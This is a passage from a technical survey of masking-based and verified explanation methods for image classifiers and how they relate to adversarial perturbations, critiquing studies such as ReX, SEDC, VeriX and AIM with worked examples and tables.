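They also tried three other attacks on the last chest X-ray unit. The basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step, gave 4.3. A saliency-based attack, which pushes a few pixels to their extreme values, gave 7.8. PGD gave −0.4.

These results weaken Yang and colleagues' proposal to detect attacks with the measure. On the X-ray unit, its size under masking (1.2) falls within the range seen under attack (0.4 to 7.8). Its sign separates masking from the attack for all three units on ImageNet, where masking gives positive values and the attack negative ones, but not on Fashion-MNIST, where both give negative values. The basic iterative method and PGD are nearly the same procedure, yet they produce opposite signs on the same unit, which suggests that values this small are mostly noise. Yang and colleagues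 give no error bars to check this. They also give no detection rates, so it is unclear how many attacked images the measure would catch or how many clean ones it would flag by mistake. Two different X-ray units have the same clean value to five digits, which may be a copying error.

The formula can also hide large effects. Suppose a unit is 0 or 1 equally often, and the class's probability is 0.5 when the unit is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. The average probability is 0.7, so setting the unit to 0 has an effect of −0.2 and setting it to 1 has an effect of +0.2. These effects average to zero, although switching the unit from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.4. Always setting the unit to 0 avoids this problem, but effects of opposite sign can still cancel across images.

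The masks are placed at random, so the experiment cannot show which part of an image mattered. In a separate test, the researchers masked known symptoms on X-rays and found an effect of −0.00016, but they did not compare this with the effect of masking other parts of the lungs. They also propose a causal effect map, which weights each pixel by the effect on a chosen class, as an alternative to class activation maps that is more sensitive to attacks. Their only evidence for it is a set of example images.

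Masking a tenth of an X-ray reduced the last unit's effect more than a thousandfold. The lost content can hardly explain so large a drop. The masked images may have been so unnatural that the unit no longer worked as it does on ordinary X-rays, or the values with and without masking may not be comparable.

### Changing the foreground or the background

A region that follows the main object's boundary is more informative. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One test set gave each object a background from another image of its own class, and a second gave it a background from a random class. Cutting and pasting creates flaws in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background's class. This control serves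 the same purpose as the random regions in step 5.

The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on images from the nine classes. Networks trained only on backgrounds still classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the test images, a network trained on the ordinary photographs classified the full image correctly but misclassified it when the object was placed on a random background.

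Xiao and colleagues then searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network output the background's class. A single background from an insect photograph made the network classify up to 52% of objects from other classes as "insect".

This search resembles an attack because it looks for the worst case without changing the correct label. But it has no perturbation budget, so a new background can change pixel values by far more than 8/255. The search shows that networks rely on backgrounds, but not whether small perturbations exploit that reliance, since an attack might act on the object instead. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with different backgrounds, but it was less accurate than an ordinary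 network on the original photographs. Attacking both networks with the same perturbation budget would be a good test of whether background reliance contributes to adversarial vulnerability.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, disturbed the two regions with noise instead of replacing them. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, with a hand-drawn outline of every object. They added Gaussian noise to the object alone or to the background alone, at seven strengths from 30/255 to 210/255, ten times per image and strength. With $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$ as the accuracies under foreground and background noise, and $\bar a$ as their mean, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

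$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)} .$$

The denominator is the largest gap that a network with mean accuracy $\bar a$ could have. If accuracy is 90% under background noise and 70% under foreground noise, the score is 0.5. Accuracies of 60% and 40% have the same gap but give a score of 0.2, because a much wider gap was possible.

Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, though for ships the reverse was often true. Grad-CAM maps suggest why. In the ship photographs where the maps highlighted the object least, they highlighted water and coasts. As the noise grew stronger, the score rose for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, but stayed about the same for ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores, which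 was surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability.

A low score doesn't by itself mean heavy use of the background. If accuracy under background noise stays at 60% while training raises accuracy under foreground noise from 40% to 50%, the score falls from 0.2 to 0.11, although the network has become no more sensitive to the background. However, Moayeri and colleagues found other evidence that adversarially trained ResNets rely heavily on the background. When they turned the backgrounds plain grey, these networks were among those that lost the most accuracy.

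These tests provide little evidence about how attacks succeed. Random noise reduces accuracy far less than an attack of the same size, so a network may withstand strong noise in a region and still be easy to attack there. The study is more useful as a check on saliency maps. Moayeri and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects and found similar results across networks, so the maps would not have revealed the large differences in how the networks responded to noise.

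### Suppressing shape, texture or colour

Researchers can also remove a property from the whole image. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that convolutional networks tended to classify the images by texture, whereas people classified them by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture also covered the background, which gave it more space than the shape. A network's choice between two conflicting cues also doesn't show how much it depends on either.

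They therefore suppressed one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 3 × 3 for overall shape and 6 × 6 for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images in 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

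| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. But their treatments removed shape more thoroughly than texture. On the study's own scales, where an unaltered image scores 1, the smoothing filter left 0.52 of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 0.18 of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5%. Their tests with two cues suppressed at once give the conclusion some support, since accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only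 texture and close to zero with only colour.

Comparing networks under the same treatment avoids this problem, but the modern training recipe may include altered images that resemble the test images, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. The rise from 27.6% to 61.8% might then have occurred because the network became used to images with scrambled or missing pieces, rather than because it depends less on local shape.

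The cues a network relies on also vary with the kind of image it is trained on. In most medical datasets, removing colour hurt the performance of ResNet-50 networks more than removing any other cue, while networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than the others did. These results don't show which cue an attack changes. A perturbation of 8/255 leaves an object's shape, texture and colour looking almost the same to a person. To connect cue reliance to attacks, a researcher could split a successful perturbation into fine and coarse patterns, apply each separately and see which one lowers the margin.

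### How the fill distorts the result

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, examined how the fill itself affects the prediction. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tracked ResNet-50's predictions. After they removed half of each image at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle, depending on which patches were missing. Both labels are reasonable for a picture full of black squares. With a quarter of the image removed, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original subject.

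The network also changed its answers quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least important patches first, so the black squares probably affected its answers more than the loss of content did. The researchers call this effect missingness bias.

Removing image regions by filling them with a solid colour can make an explanation almost worthless. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and found that the regions it ranked highest agreed little more than random rankings would. In a second test, they masked the regions ranked highest by LIME on the same network, by LIME on a copy trained from a different random start, by LIME on a vision transformer, and by a random ranking. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so without the random ranking for comparison, each LIME ranking would have looked like a successful explanation.

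A fill can also leave behind the information it is supposed to remove. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, masked the exact area of the bird and gave the results to a classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals. It still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring and 13.3% after greying out. Blurring keeps some of the bird's colours, and greying out keeps its outline. When they blurred the whole of each image in a separate set of 2,000, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

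Low accuracy after masking doesn't prove that a fill removes information well. Filling the birds with random noise gave the lowest accuracy, 4.4%, although their outlines were still visible. The noise may have pushed the classifier towards other classes instead of merely hiding the birds. The predicted classes can help distinguish these possibilities. If many different birds are classified as the same unrelated object, the fill is the likely cause.

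### Retraining, dropping patches and generating content

If black squares confuse a network because it has never seen them, training it on them should help. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with a random 50% of the patches blacked out. The retrained network changed its predictions much less readily when patches were removed, and LIME's rankings for it now beat random ones.

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses pixel removal to evaluate saliency maps. The evaluator removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, trains new copies of the network on the altired images and measures how much accuracy drops. A large drop means the removed pixels contained information that the new copies could not get from the remaining pixels.

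Retraining a network on images with regions removed tests what a new network can learn without those regions, not what the original network used. Suppose that a dog's ears and its snout each identify the breed, and that the original network uses only the ears. If someone removes the ears and retrains, the new network learns to use the snout and loses no accuracy, so the ears seem unimportant. The difference matters even more for adversarial vulnerability, because retraining changes the weights and therefore the gradients that an attack follows. A test on the new network thus cannot explain why a particular perturbation fooled the original one.

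Vision transformers allow regions to be removed without a fill. A convolutional network slides filters over a grid of pixels and needs a value at every position. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position, and it can process any number of tokens. To remove a region, Jain and colleagues deleted its tokens. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. With no retraining, LIME's rankings for this network clearly outperformed random rankings and those made for ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) includes similar examples where transformers classify partly deleted images correctly and ResNet-50 assigns the masked versions to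 plausible but wrong classes.

Dropping tokens from a vision transformer can only remove whole patches, and the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the network could in principle detect the shape of the gap. The method also can't be used to explain convolutional networks. Because convolutional networks and vision transformers respond so differently to masking, comparing them by blacking out pixels may measure how well they tolerate black squares more than how they use the image.

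Another remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content. Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter, a network trained to complete images with missing parts. When it replaced the birds with plausible scenery, the classifier recognised 8.9% of them. Blurred birds were three times as recognisable as inpainted ones and greyed-out birds 1.5 times, although Agarwal and Nguyen give the ratio as three for both. The classifier may have recognised the 8.9% partly from the surroundings, since Xiao and colleagues found that backgrounds alone reveal a lot about what an image shows.

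An inpainter fills a gap using what surrounds it, so the test measures how much a region adds to what its surroundings already suggest. When the mask covered only part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and the probability fell less than it had with a grey patch. Removing a wheel could have almost no effect even if the wheel is essential to the classifier, because the inpainter draws another one. Inpainting also fails when too little of the image remains. When everything except a bird was masked, the inpainter filled the background with feathers and beaks.

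### Using the attack as the fill

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, take the fill from an attack on the same image. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, is meant for testing saliency maps. It runs PGD on the whole image to obtain $x^{\text{adv}}$, then copies the attacked values into the chosen pixels:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}} .$$

They choose a budget large enough that accuracy falls to about the level of guessing when every pixel comes from the attacked image. They then replace 5%, 10% and so on up to 50% of the pixels, once starting with those that the saliency map ranks highest and once with those that it ranks lowest. If the map is accurate, the first order should do more damage. The main score averages the difference,

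$$\mathrm{ABC} = \frac{\overline{a}_{\text{low}}-\overline{a}_{\text{high}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{all}}} ,$$

where $\overline{a}_{\text{high}}$ is the accuracy with the highest-ranked pixels replaced, averaged over all the steps, $\overline{a}_{\text{low}}$ is the same average for the lowest-ranked pixels, $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on the original images, and $a_{\text{all}}$ is the accuracy with every pixel replaced.

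A random map should score zero because its ranking is arbitrary. Averaged over three image datasets and three convolutional networks, random maps scored 0.000 with adversarial values, 0.022 with interpolation from neighbouring pixels and −0.001 with zeros. Hsieh and colleagues present passing this check as an advantage of their method across images, sound and brain recordings, but filling with zeros also passes it for images.

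Another of their scores shows the weakness of zeros more clearly. It measures the share of the possible accuracy loss that occurs when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. With zeros, random pixels caused 76% of the possible loss, the same as the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. With adversarial values, random pixels caused 53% and Grad-CAM's top pixels 72%. Random pixels probably matched Grad-CAM's when zeros were used because they are scattered and disrupt the whole image, while Grad-CAM's form a compact area. Random controls should therefore match the region's shape as well as its area.

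Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two orders of replacement agree on which saliency methods are best. Adversarial values gave the highest agreement in five of nine dataset and network combinations. Interpolation gave the highest in the other four, including all three on ImageNet, where its correlations were 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial values. Zeros often produced negative correlations, so the methods that looked best in one order looked worst in the other. For images, the results favour adversarial values over zeros but not consistently over interpolation. The image tests did not include transformers.

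The method is a questionable measure of what a network normally relies on, because adversarial values add evidence for a wrong class as well as removing evidence for the correct one. A region can score highly because it is a good place to attack, even if the network makes little use of it on clean images. This is an advantage for studying adversarial vulnerability, since the test measures how much damage part of a perturbation does on its own. The method also avoids most of the fill problem, because every pixel of $x'$ comes from either the clean or the attacked image. Under an L-infinity budget, $x'$ is therefore never further from the clean image than the attacked image is.

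Among the saliency methods, plain gradients scored 0.36, below Grad-CAM at 0.53, although PGD builds its perturbation from gradients. Pixels with large gradients tend to be scattered, and a perturbation may be much less effective when only isolated pixels of it remain. Grad-CAM highlights compact areas, which would keep the perturbation's local patterns intact.

The same two images allow the opposite test, in which the researcher starts from the attacked image and restores a region to its clean values. The two tests can give different answers about which regions are responsible. Suppose the clean margin is 1 and an attack lowers it by 0.6 in each of two regions, giving −0.2. Copying either region's perturbation into the clean image leaves the margin at 0.4, so neither perturbation alone changes the label. Restoring either region in the attacked image raises the margin to 0.4, so the error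 requires both perturbations. Researchers looking for the smallest region responsible for an error must therefore specify whether they want one that causes the error when perturbed or one that corrects it when restored.

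## Finding the smallest regions that fix or change a prediction

Masking one region at a time can miss every region that matters. Suppose a classifier outputs "bird" whenever it detects a head or a tail. Masking either one alone leaves the label unchanged, so neither seems to have an effect, but masking both changes the label. Researchers therefore search for the smallest set of regions that keeps the label when everything else changes, or the smallest set whose removal changes the label.

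### Actual causes and responsibility

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of an "actual cause" that handles this case by letting the experimenter change something else first. Masking one region of an image leaves the pixels of the others alone, so for a classifier the definition comes down to two tests. The head is a cause of the label "bird" if there is some set of other regions such that:

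1. with those regions masked and the head visible, the label is still "bird";
2. masking the head as well changes the label.

The tail is such a set, so the head is a cause. The same argument with the regions exchanged makes the tail a cause.

The degree of responsibility measures how much preparation the test needs. If $k$ is the smallest number of other regions that the experimenter must mask first, the responsibility is

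$$\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

Here $k=1$, so the head and the tail each have a responsibility of 1/2. A region that changes the label by itself has a responsibility of 1, and each of three interchangeable regions has 1/3.

Under Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition, the experimenter can hold other regions only at their actual values. The head alone is then no longer a cause, because the tail stays visible, but the head and tail together are a cause. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give the matching formula, which divides 1 by the number of regions involved and so again gives 1/2 for the head and tail.

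Their own measure starts from a fully masked image instead. They call a set of regions an explanation if restoring it alone brings the label back and no smaller part of it would. A region's "sufficient responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. This can reverse the scores:

| The classifier outputs "bird" if it detects | Halpern and Pearl's responsibility, each region | Sufficient responsibility, each region |
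|---|---|---|
| the head or the tail | 1/2 | 1 |
| the head and the tail | 1 | 1/2 |

The middle column shows how easily masking removes the label, and the last column shows how little of the image is needed to restore it. A region can therefore score highly on one and poorly on the other.

### The ReX algorithm

Finding exact explanations is computationally intractable for images, so Chockler and colleagues built ReX, a tool that approximates them using only the classifier's outputs.

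1. **Partition.** Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. **Test.** Mask combinations of rectangles and record which ones leave the label unchanged. Fifteen combinations leave at least one rectangle visible, and one of these is the original image, so this takes 14 new runs.
3. **Refine.** Give each rectangle a responsibility score and cut the responsible ones into four again. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one intact while cutting up the other, then swap them. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
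4. **Rank.** Repeat the process from 20 random partitions, spread each rectangle's score evenly over its pixels, and combine the results into one ranking.
5. **Extract.** Start with everything masked and restore pixels in ranked order until the original label returns.

The scoring rule is unclear because the description of the algorithm conflicts with a worked example. In the description, a rectangle's score depends on how many other rectangles must be masked, which would give 1/2 in the head-or-tail case and agree with Halpern and Pearl. But in the example, two rectangles that are both needed each score 1/2, which follows the definition of sufficient responsibility.

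Refinement also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues concede that this assumption could fail, especially for adversarial images, but say they do not encounter this in practice. Their test images were ordinary photographs, some with a black patch pasted on, so the experiments do not show how well ReX works on attacked images.

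They compared ReX with eight other tools, applying the extraction step to every tool's ranking. Area is the share of the image the extracted set covers. The insertion score measures the classifier's confidence as pixels are restored in ranked order, relative to its confidence in the full image, so a good ranking should score high. The deletion score measures confidence as pixels are removed, starting with the top-ranked, and by convention a low score is good. The table gives averages on ImageNet for six of the tools. RISE ranks pixels by masking the image at random many times, while KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values.

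| Tool | ResNet-50: area | Insertion | Deletion | Vision transformer: area | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 | 62.8% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33.6% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 38.7% | 0.56 | 0.09 |
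| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 54.8% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

ReX found the smallest sets on both networks. This is partly to be expected, since ReX ranks regions by masking them and checking the label, and the extraction step works the same way. ReX's lead on insertion does not extend to the vision transformer, where LIME scored higher on all four of the study's datasets.

Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of quality because it penalises redundancy. For example, one photograph of a starfish contained four separate sets of pixels that each produced the label "starfish". ReX ranked all four highly, so the classifier's confidence stayed high until most of them had been deleted.

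A poor ranking can also get a low deletion score. KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, as they would be for a random ranking, yet it beats ReX on deletion on ResNet-50. Removing scattered pixels probably damages the whole image at once, as it did with random pixels in the tests by Hsieh and colleagues.

### The smallest removal that changes the label

ReX looks for regions that preserve a label. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, look for regions whose removal changes it. For an image $I$ with label $c$, an evidence counterfactual is a set of segments $E$ such that

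$$C(I\setminus E)\neq c \quad\text{and}\quad C(I\setminus E')=c \ \text{ for every proper subset } E'\subset E,$$

where $C$ is the classifier. In the head-or-tail case, the only such set is the head and tail together.

The SEDC algorithm divides the image into segments of similar pixels and tries removing each one. If no single removal changes the label, it takes the segment whose removal lowered the predicted class's score most and tries removing each remaining segment along with it. It keeps extending whichever set lowers the score most until removing some set changes the label. For a photograph of a chihuahua, removing two of 37 segments, both near the nose, changed the label to "French bulldog". This took at least 73 runs of the classifier, 37 with one segment removed and 36 with two.

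The search prioritizes sets of segments whose removal already lowers the class score. If removing the head barely changes the score for "bird", the algorithm may try many irrelevant segments before extending that set. The set it finds may also contain unnecessary segments. Vermeire and Martens checked for this on 100 photographs of cats by testing the subsets of each result. In 96 cases every segment was necessary, in two a smaller set was enough, and in two the check ran out of time.

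They also tested LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on the same number of photographs. For each method, they removed as many of the highest-ranked segments as SEDC had needed. The label changed in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. SEDC's rate was 100% because it searches until the label changes. The lower rates for LIME and SHAP show that a ranking of regions by importance often fails to identify a set that changes the decision.

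A variant of SEDC aims for a particular class. At each step it favours the removal that most raises the target class's score relative to the predicted class's. Vermeire and Martens applied it to 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target. For 86% of them, it found a removal that corrected the label within 15 seconds. In one photograph of a beacon that the network had labelled "missile", the removed region contained clouds that looked like an exhaust plume.

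The same search could look for a small region of an attacked image whose restoration to its clean values corrects the error.

### Why every attack must touch every sufficient set

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a formal link between explanations and attacks. It defines an explanation as a smallest set of pixel values that guarantees a label whatever values the other pixels take, and a counterexample as a smallest set that guarantees some other label. The paper proves that every explanation and every counterexample give different values to at least one pixel. Otherwise, some image would match both, and the classifier would have to give it two different labels.

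They demonstrated the theorem on small networks that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 6 in images whose pixels are either black or white. In one image of a 5, they let 20 pixels vary and held the rest fixed. As in the head-or-tail case, but with 20 alternatives, making any one of these pixels black guaranteed the label "5", and the only counterexample made all 20 white.

These explanations allow pixels to take any value, whereas an attack has a perturbation budget. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, separates the 2019 theorem from a later duality that concerns a single input. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add the budget to the single-input version. For an image $x$ with label $c$, a set of pixels $S$ is sufficient within the budget $\varepsilon$ if

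$$x'_S=x_S \ \text{ and }\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(x')=c .$$

In words, no permitted change to the other pixels can alter the label.

Every adversarial change must therefore alter at least one pixel in every sufficient set. Let $x'$ be an adversarial example within the budget, and let $D$ be the set of pixels that differ between $x$ and $x'$. If $D$ had no pixel in common with some sufficient set $S$, then $x'$ would agree with $x$ on $S$ and lie within the budget, so by definition its label would be $c$. This is a contradiction, because $x'$ is adversarial and its label is not $c$.

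Conversely, suppose a set $D$ shares at least one pixel with every sufficient set. Then the pixels outside $D$ can't form a sufficient set, so some permitted change to $D$ alone must alter the label. An attacker can therefore succeed by changing only pixels in $D$ exactly when $D$ shares a pixel with every sufficient set.

This also sets a minimum size for an attack. If an image has four sufficient sets with no pixels in common, every adversarial change must alter at least four pixels.

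The perturbation budget can change which inputs must be fixed to guarantee a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three inputs, all equal to 1, and a classifier that outputs class 1 if $0<x_1<2$ and $4x_1\ge x_2+x_3$. If the inputs can take any value, all three must be fixed to guarantee the label. If the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing $x_1$ is enough, because $x_2+x_3$ can't rise above 3 and $4x_1=4$.

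The theorem does not apply to the sets that ReX finds, because ReX tests each set against one particular fill. Suppose the margin for "bird" is $h-5b$, where the head gives $h=1$, the background gives $b=0.1$, and masking sets either value to 0. The margin is 0.5 on the clean image and 1 with the background masked, so the head passes ReX's test for sufficiency. But an attack that raises $b$ to 0.25 lowers the margin to −0.25 without changing the head.

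### Guaranteed sets

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute sets that carry the full guarantee. Their tool uses a verifier, a program that can prove that no input within given limits changes the label. It works through the pixels one at a time:

1. Rank the pixels from least to most sensitive by altering each one and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence.
2. Take the next pixel and ask the verifier whether changing it, together with all the pixels already released, could alter the label within the budget.
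3. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, release the pixel. Otherwise, keep it in the sufficient set and save the altered image that the verifier found.
4. Continue until every pixel has been either released or kept.

An ordinary attack such as PGD can't replace the verifier, because if it misses an adversarial example, the procedure releases a pixel it should have kept and the guarantee is lost. A verifier that is sometimes inconclusive preserves the guarantee but makes the sets larger. On MNIST, switching to a faster verifier of this kind increased the average set size from 181 to 331 of the 784 pixels and reduced the average time from 175 to 106 seconds.

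These figures are for an L-infinity budget of 5% of the brightness range. Testing pixels in random order gave sets of 294 pixels on average, so the procedure does not necessarily find the smallest possible set. It ensures only that no pixel in the set can be released without losing the guarantee. For German traffic signs, with a budget of 0.5%, the procedure averaged 14 minutes per image. Checking a network exactly is NP-hard, which limits the method to small networks and images.

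Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, an earlier method that looks for segments that almost always preserve a label. They replaced the rest of each image with content from 1,000 other images, and only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations kept the label every time. They list VeriX's sets as 100% robust, but the comparison is uneven because VeriX guarantees the label only against small changes, while Anchors was tested with entirely new backgrounds.

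If no permitted change to any pixel can alter the label, the sufficient set is empty. A smaller guaranteed set can therefore mean a more robust prediction. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one at a budget of 5%:

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
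|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 23.7% | 82.7% |
| Correctly classified clean images with an empty set | 4% | 52.3% |
| Average set size for the other correctly classified clean images | 177 pixels | 128 pixels |

Counting the empty sets as zero would widen the gap to about 170 pixels against 61. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to adversarial training teaching a network to attend to fewer, more important pixels, but the figures allow another explanation. A guaranteed set contains the pixels that someone would have to protect to block every attack, so making the network less sensitive to every pixel would also shrink the set.

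### Overinterpretation

Very small sets of pixels can be sufficient for a prediction when the rest of the image is masked. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, found that CIFAR-10 networks made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked. People could not recognise the object in the remaining pixels, about 51 of 1,024. The paper calls this overinterpretation, meaning that a network is confident in a class because of a pattern that means nothing to a person.

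Unlike an adversarial example, a masked image leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. The patterns in those pixels carry enough information to achieve high test accuracy on the dataset. A network that uses them is therefore responding to real regularities in its training data, although these may not hold elsewhere.

The ReX results are similar in that 3.3% of an ImageNet photograph was enough, on average, for ResNet-50 to keep its original label. But ReX requires only that the original class remain the top prediction, whereas overinterpretation requires high confidence. In both cases, the values used to fill the hidden pixels may contribute to the result. The pixels ReX keeps often show a recognisable part of the object.

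### Do small sufficient sets make attacks easier?

If a network can decide from a few pixels, how easy it is to attack through those pixels depends on how the budget limits the attack. For example, suppose two classifiers receive the same image of 100 pixels, all with brightness 1. The first classifier's margin is the brightness of a single pixel minus 0.5, and the second's is the average brightness of all 100 pixels minus 0.5. Both margins are 0.5 on the clean image. Masking a pixel turns it black.

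| | Single-pixel classifier | Averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set under masking | 1 pixel | 51 pixels |
| Smallest guaranteed set at an L-infinity budget of 0.6 | 1 pixel | 17 pixels |
| L-infinity change that brings the margin to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 change that brings the margin to zero | 0.5 | 5 |
| Pixels to black out before the margin reaches zero or below | 1 | 50 |

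Under the L-infinity norm, the two classifiers are equally easy to attack, because the attacker can darken all 100 pixels at once. Under the L2 norm, the single-pixel classifier fails at a tenth of the budget needed to fool the other, and it is also much weaker against an attacker who can change only a few pixels. Concentrated evidence can therefore cause vulnerability to some attacks, but a small sufficient set does not by itself explain failure at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

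In real networks, the size of the sufficient sets and the network's vulnerability could also share a cause. Training that rewards any pattern that predicts the label could produce both small sufficient sets and sensitivity to faint patterns spread over the whole image. The comparison of MNIST networks can't separate these possibilities, because adversarial training directly changes the network's sensitivity and also changes the size of the sets.

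A better test would change how many regions a network relies on, then measure its resistance to attack. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a training method that could be used for this. The method searches for a small set of regions whose removal changes the network's prediction and replaces them with natural background. It then trains the network on both the original and the altered images with the correct label, so the network has to learn to recognise the object from what remains. In the bird example, a network that relied only on the head would have to learn the tail as well.

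The paper reports better accuracy on ordinary test images and on images that differ from the training data, such as drawings. These gains are consistent with the network using more evidence, but they do not establish resistance to attack. The tail detector could be as sensitive to small perturbations as the head detector, and an L-infinity attack can alter both at once. A researcher could isolate the effect of the critical regions by training a second network on images with random regions of the same size and shape replaced, then attacking both networks with the same L-infinity and L2 budgets. If reliance on a few regions causes vulnerability, the network trained on images with critical regions replaced should resist better, and the toy classifiers suggest that the difference would be larger under L2.

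## Restricting an attack to chosen image regions

The theorem about sufficient sets determines whether an attack can succeed by changing only certain pixels. To measure the effect of such a restriction more finely, a researcher allows changes only within chosen regions, runs the attack again, and compares the smallest successful perturbation with the one found without the restriction. This intervention constrains the attacker and leaves the original image and the network unchanged. If excluding a bird's head from the allowed regions doubles the size of the perturbation needed, the unrestricted attack depended heavily on the head.

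### The cost of a restricted attack

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, define this quantity for an image $x$ with label $c$ and a set of pixels $S$:

$$\mathrm{cost}(S)=\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq c \ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0 \text{ for every } i\notin S .$$

Restricting an attack to chosen pixels can test a saliency map. If the map's top-ranked pixels matter to the classifier's prediction, an attack limited to them should need only a small perturbation, and an attack limited to the remaining pixels should need a large one.

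Restricting an attack to chosen regions avoids having to pick a fill colour, as tests that remove regions must. Blacking out a dark dog barely changes the image, so tests that fill with black favour saliency maps that highlight bright pixels. A restricted attack can also find areas that matter because they are empty. In an image of a white handwritten "2" on a black background, adding strokes in certain blank areas turns the digit into a 0, 8 or 9, but blacking out those areas has no effect because they are already black.

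In the guaranteed sets of the previous section, a set of pixels is sufficient within a budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when an attack restricted to all the other pixels needs a perturbation larger than $\varepsilon$.

Computing the exact size of the smallest successful perturbation within a region is intractable for modern networks. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on that size, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Hsieh and colleagues used PGD because verifiers were slow and often gave much looser estimates, and they reset the pixels outside the region at every step. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proposes a binary search with a verifier instead.

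### Dividing the cost among regions

A single cost describes a whole set of regions. To score each region separately, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats the regions as players in a game and computes their Shapley values. The paper's attacks are targeted, meaning they succeed only if the network outputs one particular wrong class $t$.

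1. Divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 regions.
2. Choose a set $S$ of regions that the attack may change. Build a mask $M^{(S)}$ that is 1 inside those regions and 0 elsewhere.
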